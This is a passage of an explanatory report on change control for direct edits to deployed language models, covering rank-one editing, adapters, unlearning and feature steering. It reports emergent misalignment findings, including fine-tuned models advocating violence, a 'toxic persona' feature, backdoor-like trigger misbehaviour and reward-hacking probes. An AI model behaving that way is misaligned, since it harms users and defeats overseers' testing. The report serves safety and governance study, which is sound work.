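# Change control for direct edits to deployed AI models

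## What a direct edit to a deployed model is and how it is made

A direct edit changes one piece of a trained AI model's behaviour without training it again from scratch. If a chatbot gives a wrong date or refuses harmless requests, its developer can overwrite a small share of the model's stored numbers or adjust the signals inside the model while it runs. Neither approach needs much computing power. A method from 2022 replaces one fact in a small language model in about two seconds on a single graphics card, and nothing prevents a developer from doing the same to a model that people are already using.

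Direct edits are hard to supervise because they take few resources. Companies test a model before release, and the results describe the model as it was during the tests. Retraining usually requires a budget and weeks of machine time, which an organisation can hardly miss, but an edit may leave only a slightly different file or one extra line in the program that runs the model.

### Weights, activations and the system around them

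A large language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

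The weights are the stored numbers that the layers use to multiply and shift their inputs. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user until somebody replaces the file. Activations are the numbers the layers produce as they process a particular text, so they differ between tokens and between requests. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

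The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions, is an approximation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushes a model towards four different tasks depending only on its strength. Hewitt also trained a pair of vectors that each work for their own task but produce an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt grants that adding vectors works well in practice, but the results mean that a label such as "honesty" holds only for the strengths at which someone has tested the direction.

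Customers rarely use a model on its own. The provider, the company that puts it on the market, makes it part of a served system. A system prompt places hidden instructions ahead of the user's text, classifiers screen inputs and outputs, and a router may send easy questions to a cheaper model. A change to any of these can alter the answers without changing the model. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, leave output filters out of their catalogue of 48 techniques because the filters don't change the model, but add that they may still matter to regulators. A direct edit acts on the model itself. A weight edit changes the stored weights, while a feature edit changes the model's internal activity during use and leaves the stored weights alone.

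### Change control

Change control is a procedure under which no change reaches users until someone has recorded, classified, tested and approved it. Drug and device regulators require it because an approval rests on evidence about one particular product. A clinical trial, for example, tests tablets from one manufacturing process. If the manufacturer then replaces a solvent or moves production to another site, somebody has to show that the new tablets are close enough to the old ones for the trial evidence to apply. Requiring a new trial for every change would halt improvement, but without any check the approval would rest on evidence about a product that is no longer made. Regulators therefore match the scrutiny to the likely effect of the change. Software in medical devices raises the same problem more often, and the US Food and Drug Administration can now authorise a predetermined change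 control plan along with a device. The plan lists future changes that then need no new submission. Safety tests on a language model are likewise evidence about the particular weights and settings that the testers ran.

### Rank-one knowledge editing

The best-documented weight edits replace single facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of each feed-forward block as a lookup table. The first of the block's two matrices, followed by a simple nonlinear step, turns the incoming vector into a "key". The second matrix turns the key into a "value", which the block adds to the residual stream. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key encodes the subject and the value carries what the model has stored about it, including the city it is in.

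To find the right layer to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, and the probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activation at one token in one layer. Restoring the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points, and most of the effect there came through the feed-forward blocks. They made their edits nearby, at layer 18.

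The edit itself is one formula:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the second matrix of the feed-forward block in the chosen layer, and W' is its replacement.
- k\* is the key for the subject, the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name.
- v\* is the value that W should return for that key if the model is to give the new answer.
- Wk\* is what W returns now, so v\* − Wk\* is the error to correct.
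- C summarises the layer's ordinary inputs. It is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys k, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- C⁻¹k\* is the key after a reweighting that reduces its overlap with common inputs. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is a column vector, the direction in which the output moves. Its denominator is a single number that makes W'k\* equal v\* exactly.

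A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of matrix change, and hence the name.

The editor makes the change in three steps. First, the editor runs the subject's name through the model after a number of random openings and averages the resulting keys to get a k\* that holds across contexts. Second, with all weights frozen, the editor uses gradient descent to find the output vector v\* that makes the new answer most likely. A penalty term keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" stable, so that changing the Space Needle's location doesn't stop the model from treating it as a tower. Third, the editor computes W' and replaces W with it. The insertion works in one direction only. A model that now completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" will not necessarily name the Space Needle when asked for landmarks in Paris.

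The update also changes the outputs for other inputs, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (1, 1). Then Wk\* = (1, 0), the error is (0, 1), the denominator is 1 and Λ = (0, 1). The update adds 1 to the lower left entry of W, so W' has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 1), as intended. But the input (0.6, 0.8), which the edit was not meant to affect, used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0.6, 1.4). In general, the output for an input k shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is the input's overlap with the reweighted key. Only inputs with zero overlap keep exactly the same output, and keys for related subjects can be expected to overlap.

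ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. The keys of all the new facts go side by side into a matrix K₁, their errors go into a matrix R, and the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the part of C, multiplied by a factor that sets how much weight old associations get against new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the difference, ROME imposes the new fact as an equality while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. In the two-number example, with C₀ the identity, MEMIT would stop halfway, at (1, 0.5). It makes up the shortfall by spreading the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order, recomputes the remaining error after each, and gives the next layer its share: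 a sixth of the error at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and all of the remainder at layer 8. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the desired answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) puts the time for a batch of that size at about nine hours for GPT-J and 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model, which works out at between one and four seconds a fact.

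Both methods trade new knowledge against old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade. They collect keys for knowledge that should survive, in practice from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and compute a projection matrix P that deletes from any update the part that would act on those keys. The update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that a new edit disturbs them less, and the identity matrix I keeps the solution stable. If P is exact, the protected keys return the same values as before. In practice it is not exact. Real key collections leave almost no direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free when its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the protected keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it extends only to knowledge that the sample represents.

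The table uses the same two-number example to show where the disturbance goes. It gives the shift in the second coordinate in three cases. In the first, C is the identity. In the second, C reflects frequent inputs along (0.6, 0.8) and equals the identity plus nine times the outer product of that vector with itself. In the third, a projection without AlphaEdit's stabilising term protects (0.6, 0.8) completely.

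| Input | C is the identity | (0.6, 0.8) is frequent | (0.6, 0.8) is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

Protecting the familiar input shifts the disturbance onto (0, 1), which the plain edit had left unchanged. The example exaggerates this effect because it has only two dimensions, which leaves no other direction for the update, while a real layer has thousands. Still, protecting a list of known facts may shift some disturbance onto other inputs, so preserving those facts is not enough to show that an edit is safe.

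### Adapters and unlearning

Fine-tuning, another way to edit weights, briefly continues training on a small set of examples. It counts as a direct edit here when it targets one particular behaviour. The usual way to save computing resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. In a layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. The provider can merge BA into W, which produces an ordinary weight file, or keep B and A in a separate file as an adapter and load it only for some customers.

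The training examples determine what such an edit does, and nobody chooses the key or the direction by hand. A variant described in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives the developer somewhat more control. The developer runs two small fine-tunes, one to induce a trait such as sycophancy and one to induce its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. This cancels much of what the two have in common, and the developer can add the difference to the model at a chosen strength.

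In a common form of unlearning, the developer reverses the usual training objective for a "forget" collection, such as texts on attacking computer networks, adjusting the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting it. A second term in the objective keeps performance steady on everything else. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that had gone through unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A change record that lists knowledge as "removed" may therefore describe a model that still contains it and has only stopped answering questions about it.

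### Steering vectors and clamped features

Feature edits leave the weight file unchanged and alter the activations as the model runs. The simplest kind adds a steering vector. The most widely used recipe, which *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) sets out, starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, such as polite and rude messages. The developer records the activations at one layer for both sets, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get the vector v. During use, the program adds m times v to the activations at that layer, usually at every token, where m sets the strength. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) point out in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that most research on how well this works has used multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. There is therefore less evidence about ordinary free-form answers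 than the number of papers suggests.

A finer instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to break activations into features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. For an activation vector x, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

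where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds x as a constant plus the sum of every fᵢ(x) times that feature's direction dᵢ. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest of the three had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. On a given token fewer than 300 were active on average, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A good part of what the layer carries therefore lies outside the catalogue of features.

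Clamping holds one feature at a fixed strength c, whatever the text. The developer replaces f(x) with c in the reconstruction and adds back the remainder that the autoencoder failed to capture. Everything cancels except

x' = x + (c − f(x))d

If c is 5, the edit adds 5d at a token where the feature is inactive, adds 2d where the feature already has strength 3, and subtracts 3d where it has strength 8. A steering vector of strength 5 would add 5d in all three cases.

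In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a directly edited version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. The company had turned up a feature in the model that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend ten dollars, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for pelican names, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*). Anthropic stressed that the demonstration used neither a system prompt nor fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. Although the internal change was precise, the model mentioned the bridge in most replies, whether or not it was relevant.

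### Why "weights unchanged" does not mean "model unchanged"

Golden Gate Claude ran on the same weights as the ordinary product. It would be natural to conclude that feature edits belong with prompts and settings, and weight edits with new versions of the model. The algebra does not support the division. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where h is its input and b is a stored constant called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, note that adding a steering vector gives

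Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. A provider could add the vector while the model runs, or add it once to the stored bias and ship the new file, and every input would produce the same output apart from rounding. This holds only if the same vector is added at the same strength to every token. A fixed bias can't reproduce steering that applies only to some requests or only to the tokens of the answer.

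*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) appears to contradict this because it counts only matrices as weights, and so holds that a constant offset cannot go into the weights. A matrix cannot add a constant, since it always turns a zero input into a zero output. The offset needs a bias term, which many language models lack in the relevant layers, so the provider would have to add one. The paper also shows that another feature edit fits into the existing matrices. To delete a direction d (of length one) from a block's output, the provider can subtract the component along d at run time, or replace the output matrix W with W − ddᵀW, which has the same effect without extra computation at run time.

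A bias cannot reproduce a clamp, because the amount a clamp adds, c − f(x), changes with the input. A fixed change to an existing matrix cannot reproduce it either, because ReLU makes f(x) nonlinear. Below the ReLU threshold the clamp adds a constant amount, and above it the amount falls as f(x) grows. To store a clamp permanently, the provider would have to add a new nonlinear unit to the network.

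Some weight edits can also be described as activation steering. A rank-one weight change adds one fixed direction to the layer's output, scaled by the input's dot product with another fixed vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes rank-one adapters in image generators as steering vectors whose strength depends on the input. ROME has the same form, with Λ as the direction and C⁻¹k\* as the vector that sets the strength. For larger adapters, the conversion to steering vectors is only approximate. *First-Order Steering* (2026) obtains steering vectors from LoRA adapters by treating the adapter's effect as linear and averaging it over a sample of activations.

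A dispute in November 2026 concerned what a direct edit is and how it is made. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that tended to fall into loops while reasoning. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, around 130,000 numbers, without any gradient training, and the model's score on the mathematics problem set MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this native editing of weights. The next day, the blogger honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra had made the repair by writing Python programs, and had not read the raw numbers. Then ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, written with three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, showed that the edit amounts to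 steering, because it pushes activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activations themselves. The improvement is real under either description, and one edit can be classified both as a change to the weights and as steering of the activations.

Existing classifications still distinguish techniques that directly modify a model from those that do not. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, places fine-tuning and unlearning in the first group and steering, prompting and tool use in the second. This accurately describes which techniques change the model's files, but it fails as a guide to behaviour for constant steering vectors. The same change counts as a direct modification if an engineer stores the vector's 4,096 numbers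 in the model's files, but not if the engineer stores them elsewhere.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning, with or without adapters, is the usual way to change a released model. Rank-one editing is still mostly a research method, and the published tests of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

There is little public evidence of feature edits in products. Anthropic's model cards describe steering as part of testing before release, not in the model that customers use. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes Steer, a tool that the company Ramp built to run steering experiments on rented graphics processors. This is a vendor's case study and therefore a weak source, but it suggests that an ordinary technology company could do the engineering. Reading activations seems to be closer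 to practical use than changing them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that monitor a model's internal activity in real time for signs that it is cheating on its task. These probes only read activations, but a program that can do this at a given layer during use needs only a small addition to write to them. The absence of announced feature edits is therefore little evidence that one would be hard to introduce.

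### A hypothetical case: correcting a maximum dose

The following case is invented, including the medicine and the numbers. A provider offers an assistant that answers questions from patients and pharmacists. When asked for the maximum daily dose of a medicine called zorvadine, the assistant answers 60 mg. That was correct when the provider trained the model, but the medicines regulator has since lowered the limit to 40 mg. A line in the system prompt would correct only the provider's own assistant, because other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts. Retraining would take months, so the provider decides on a rank-one edit.

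An engineer takes "zorvadine" as the subject, "maximum daily dose" as the relation and "40 mg" as the new answer. The engineer averages the key over a set of random openings, searches for the value that makes "40 mg" the most likely answer, and overwrites one matrix in one middle layer. The model now answers "40 mg" to the original question. The edit takes less than a minute and leaves every other matrix in the model unchanged.

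The formula guarantees only that this one key now returns this one value. The model may still give the old limit when a pharmacist uses the medicine's brand name, because those tokens produce a different key. It may also still use the old limit when a patient asks whether three 20 mg tablets in a day are too many, a dose that was acceptable before but is now an overdose. The keys for other medicines in the same class probably overlap with the key for zorvadine, as (0.6, 0.8) overlapped with (1, 0), so the doses the model gives for them may have changed too.

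## What an edit changes besides its target

A single factual edit, such as the zorvadine correction, usually leaves unrelated answers alone. But it often fails to update statements that follow from the new fact, and a long series of such edits can wreck a model. Fine-tuning and feature steering sometimes change behaviour far more widely than the developer intended. Any such unintended change is called an off-target effect.

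### Facts that follow from the edited one

If an editor changes the British head of government from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. *MQuAKE* (2023) built a test from such chains of facts because earlier tests covered only the edited fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts, and that simply supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

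Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) still found this problem in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They used rules from a knowledge graph to work out what each edit implies. With ROME and fine-tuning, performance on the edited facts and on the implied ones differed by up to 24%. The question about three zorvadine tablets depends on such an implied fact.

An edited model may not have learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes failures in which the edit said either "X is Y" or "X is not Y", and the test asked either what X is or what X is not. The edited models tended to answer "Y" in every combination. The paper suggests that edits rely on shortcuts to the target words without changing the meaning behind them. ROME does little to prevent this, because its search for v\* mainly favors vectors that make the new answer likely.

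### Success rates under realistic tests

Lenient testing hid some of these failures. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that three open models of seven or eight billion weights had answered wrongly. Each edit was meant to correct one answer in a fresh copy of the model. On average, the edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual research test, but only about 39% of the time when the models had to answer as they would for a user. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2-7b-chat.

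The usual test of an edited model supplied the correct answer token by token as the model generated its own, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. It also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test counted only the first two words, which are the correct answer. On 3,000 questions put to Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop by itself lowered the score of the editing method ROME from 78.3% to 55.6%.

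Yang and colleagues found only minor damage to unrelated answers as long as each model had received just one edit.

### Successive edits

Applying 1,000 edits in a row to the same model caused severe damage. The average success rate across methods and models fell to 9.3%. A fine-tuning method held up best, at 40.5%, and the rest averaged under 3%. After 1,000 ROME edits, the models gave the corrected answer about once in a thousand times. They also lost nearly all their unrelated knowledge, scoring 0.1%, 2.8% and zero on the test of whether other answers survive. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer but made only about 2% of the corrections.

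*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a two-phase decline as edits accumulate. At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and some of its general ability. Then it abruptly loses all coherence, and further edits no longer work. An operator who checks only the latest edit could miss the first phase.

Better methods can postpone the collapse. The original ROME program computed its keys inconsistently. With the corrected version in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), GPT-J kept its performance on other tasks through successive edits. But Yang and colleagues used that corrected version, so the programming fault doesn't explain their result. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. It reports accurate, fluent answers from Llama-3-8B after 20,000 successive edits, by which point models edited with AlphaEdit and other methods had often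 collapsed or lost their earlier edits. Its evidence for fluency is a set of example answers, which is weaker than a full test of the model's abilities.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. They split a layer's activations into independent directions and compare the shift that an edit causes along each one with the usual size of the signal there:

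Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

Here cₖ is the shift along direction k, n is the number of sample inputs, and the singular value σₖ measures how much those inputs vary along that direction. When Rₖ is above 1, the edit is larger than the normal signal. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest, so a shift that is negligible along the strongest direction can exceed the normal signal along the weakest. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often pushed Rₖ above 1 in many directions. They do not claim that the weak directions carry anything important, so the formula identifies where a model is fragile but does not establish that its answers will get worse. In their experiments, however, editing the weights consistently harmed core abilities, and a simple system that looked facts up in an external store did better in every condition they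 tried.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it respond maliciously to questions unrelated to programming. The training set had 6,000 coding requests, each answered with a vulnerable program. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

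Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each training set had 6,000 questions, and they tested the models on 44 separate prompts. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch by skimming the data, did slightly more harm than obvious ones. In health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment, while code required 75%.

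Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning. Of the features that had become more active, the one with the most influence over misalignment normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a villainous one is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely but also affects answers in other conversations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering just one of them made aligned models misbehave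 in up to 62% of answers, and could also return misaligned models to near their original rates of misbehavior.

It is less certain how easily developers can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to repair Qwen2.5-14B and protect it against a second round of bad data. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Domingues and colleagues also point to earlier work in which treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain triggers.

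Their own study is the broadest comparison so far. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets with one fixed recipe and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, from sycophancy to deception, on 3,202 items outside the training topic. For each kind they computed

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate after it. A model that went from 60% to 77% would score 0.43, because it used up that fraction of the room it had left to get worse. The average for a model ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Control versions, trained on the same prompts with good answers, stayed near zero. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since its results on ordinary benchmarks fell by 6.7 percentage points. Each combination also had only one training run, so the exact ranking could shift.

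A short test can miss such changes. In the study, the insecure-code dataset scored an average of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most earlier work used. The longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination for the same models.

### Side effects of feature steering

*Evaluating Feature Steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested how adjusting 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet affected social bias. Within a moderate range of strengths, the adjustments changed bias scores without much loss of general ability. But some features had effects that their labels did not suggest. One that appeared to represent awareness of gender bias also changed the score for age bias.

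More recently, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a developer can predict such effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four small open models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B, and measured whether each feature's effect on the next word was consistent across texts and how many other features changed as a result. Steering was "rarely clean" on either measure. Statistics collected before steering, such as how close a feature's direction lies to those of its neighbours, partly predicted these problems, but the most useful statistic differed from model to model. Choosing features by predicted cleanliness made steering more consistent and reduced the disturbance to other features in GPT-2-small, but in Llama-3.1-8B it only reduced the disturbance.

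An edit's side effects also depend on the input. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used an autoencoder to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Steering improved classification on six datasets when the autoencoder had been trained on the same kind of images, but it could substantially reduce accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. To avoid this, the paper measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs each input and skips the steering when the error is too large. The same safeguard might help with language models, though the experiment covered only images.

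### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Some edits change a model's weights so little that later compression can largely undo them. Companies often make models cheaper to run through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this on models that had unlearned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also protect the model's general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After rounding to 4 bits, which allows 16 values per weight, they retained 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

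Quantization can erase a small edit by rounding the old and new weights to the same value. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 ≈ 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits, both numbers round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) states more generally that a change smaller than half the gap will probably leave the weight at the same rounded value. If weights fall evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 2 against a gap of 25 disappears 92% of the time.

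This argument also applies to edits other than unlearning. A factual correction made of small weight changes could vanish in the same way, although these experiments did not test that. If the provider in the zorvadine case also ships a 4-bit version for phones, that version may still give the old limit of 60 mg.

Newer unlearning methods are more resistant to the rounding of weights to fewer bits. *KUDA* (2026) found that unlearned knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) made unlearning in a seven-billion-weight LLaMA model much more resistant to rounding by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

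Further training can also bring knowledge back, but this is harder to establish because any model can learn the deleted material from new training. High accuracy after unlimited retraining therefore doesn't show whether any knowledge survived the unlearning. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) instead compares how quickly two models learn when given the same small amount of training: the unlearned model and a reference model trained only on the data meant to be kept. If the unlearned model is systematically faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

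### Whether the size of an edit predicts its effect

The comparisons below suggest that neither the number of weights an edit alters nor the hours of computing it takes is a reliable guide to the size of its effects. Change control would be much easier if either were, since both are easy to count.

| Comparison | Size of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect advice, GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues) | 6,000 examples in both cases | Broad misalignment only with incorrect advice |
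| One recipe on eight models (Domingues and colleagues) | Same data and adapter rank | Average shift from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear link to model size |
| One steered feature, four open models (Vetter and colleagues) | No weights changed | Up to 62% misaligned answers |

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a small change, a knowledge edit, with a large one, retraining a model on a large collection of reasoning examples. Models answered the same prompts before and after each change. For each group of prompts, one language model proposed a difference between the two sets of answers, and a second tried to use that proposal to identify which version had written new answers. On prompts chosen to draw out stereotypes, the edit produced detectable differences in about 37 of 50 groups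 and the retraining in about 25. On prompts about personal traits and opinions, the edit produced them in 41 of 135 groups and the retraining in 108. A reviewer who had seen only the stereotype prompts would have wrongly concluded that the edit changed more than the retraining did. These counts don't measure how harmful the differences are.

Computing time is also a poor guide to how much an edit changes. The fine-tuning runs that caused misalignment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Afdideh and colleagues repeat a related objection to the European Commission's compute threshold, which is a third of the compute used in the original training. The objection is that knowledge editing and steering can change behaviour substantially while using almost no compute.

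For a given model and method, the size of an edit matters. More successive edits do more damage, stronger steering has more effect, and a larger share of wrong answers in the training data makes misalignment more likely. So a developer can reasonably use size to compare two versions of the same edit, but has no good reason to set one size limit for all edits.

Overlap explains more of the results. Under ROME's formula, an edit disturbs other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, recorded the keys of 10,000 subjects, identified the directions many of them share, and removed that shared part from the key before editing. They also confined the new value to the directions that matter most for the old and new answers. When they edited 1,000 facts in models with six to eight billion weights, their method preserved unedited knowledge much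 better than AlphaEdit and made the intended corrections about as well. The persona features fit the same pattern. Bad car advice and a suggestion to rob a bank are about very different topics, but both become more likely when the toxic persona feature is active.

Some of an edit's side effects can be predicted before anyone makes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning and could predict from them which prompts would later draw misaligned answers. The same fine-tune can therefore be safe for one model, as it was for Qwen3.8-27B, and harmful for another, as it was for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues suggest a more mundane reason for Qwen's resistance: in 48 of its 64 layers, the adapter did not change the part that moves information between tokens.

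## What to record about an edit

An edit's effects depend on the model, so "fine-tuned on 6,000 examples" is a poor description of a change. A useful record identifies the exact model, what the editor did to it, and the evidence somebody else used to approve the result. It has to make sense to people who were not there, such as an engineer tracing a wrong answer six months later. Some providers publish changelogs for customers, and EU law requires some companies that modify a model to document it, but neither replaces this internal record.

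### Which model was edited and which one is running

Every record needs an identifier and a cryptographic hash for each version of the model, before and after the edit. A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes in a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash. Names are weaker evidence of which model a record describes. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version, but an alias such as "latest" can stay the same while the version it points to changes.

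Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, describe an experiment in which model weights changed partway through without anyone ordering it. Their program scans code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain them. They were comparing several models through Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically migrated them to new weight files. The first requests ran on the old files and the rest on the new ones. One of the new files was byte-identical to the reference model, so from then on that part of the experiment compared a model with itself.

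The researchers logged the hashes only at the start, so their original report listed the old files. They now check again after each part of an experiment, and they plan to log a hash with every response and exclude any run in which the hash changes or is missing. A provider can also log a hash with every response in a live service, to trace each complaint to the weights that produced the answer. This was one incident with one program, so it doesn't show how often such swaps happen.

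A compressed copy of the model needs its own hash and tests, because rounding the weights can undo an edit. Under a procedure that Ghifiardi and Rachman have planned but not yet run, the editor would have to change a full-precision version, compress it again and test the result as a separate product, rather than edit the deployed compressed file.

### The change itself

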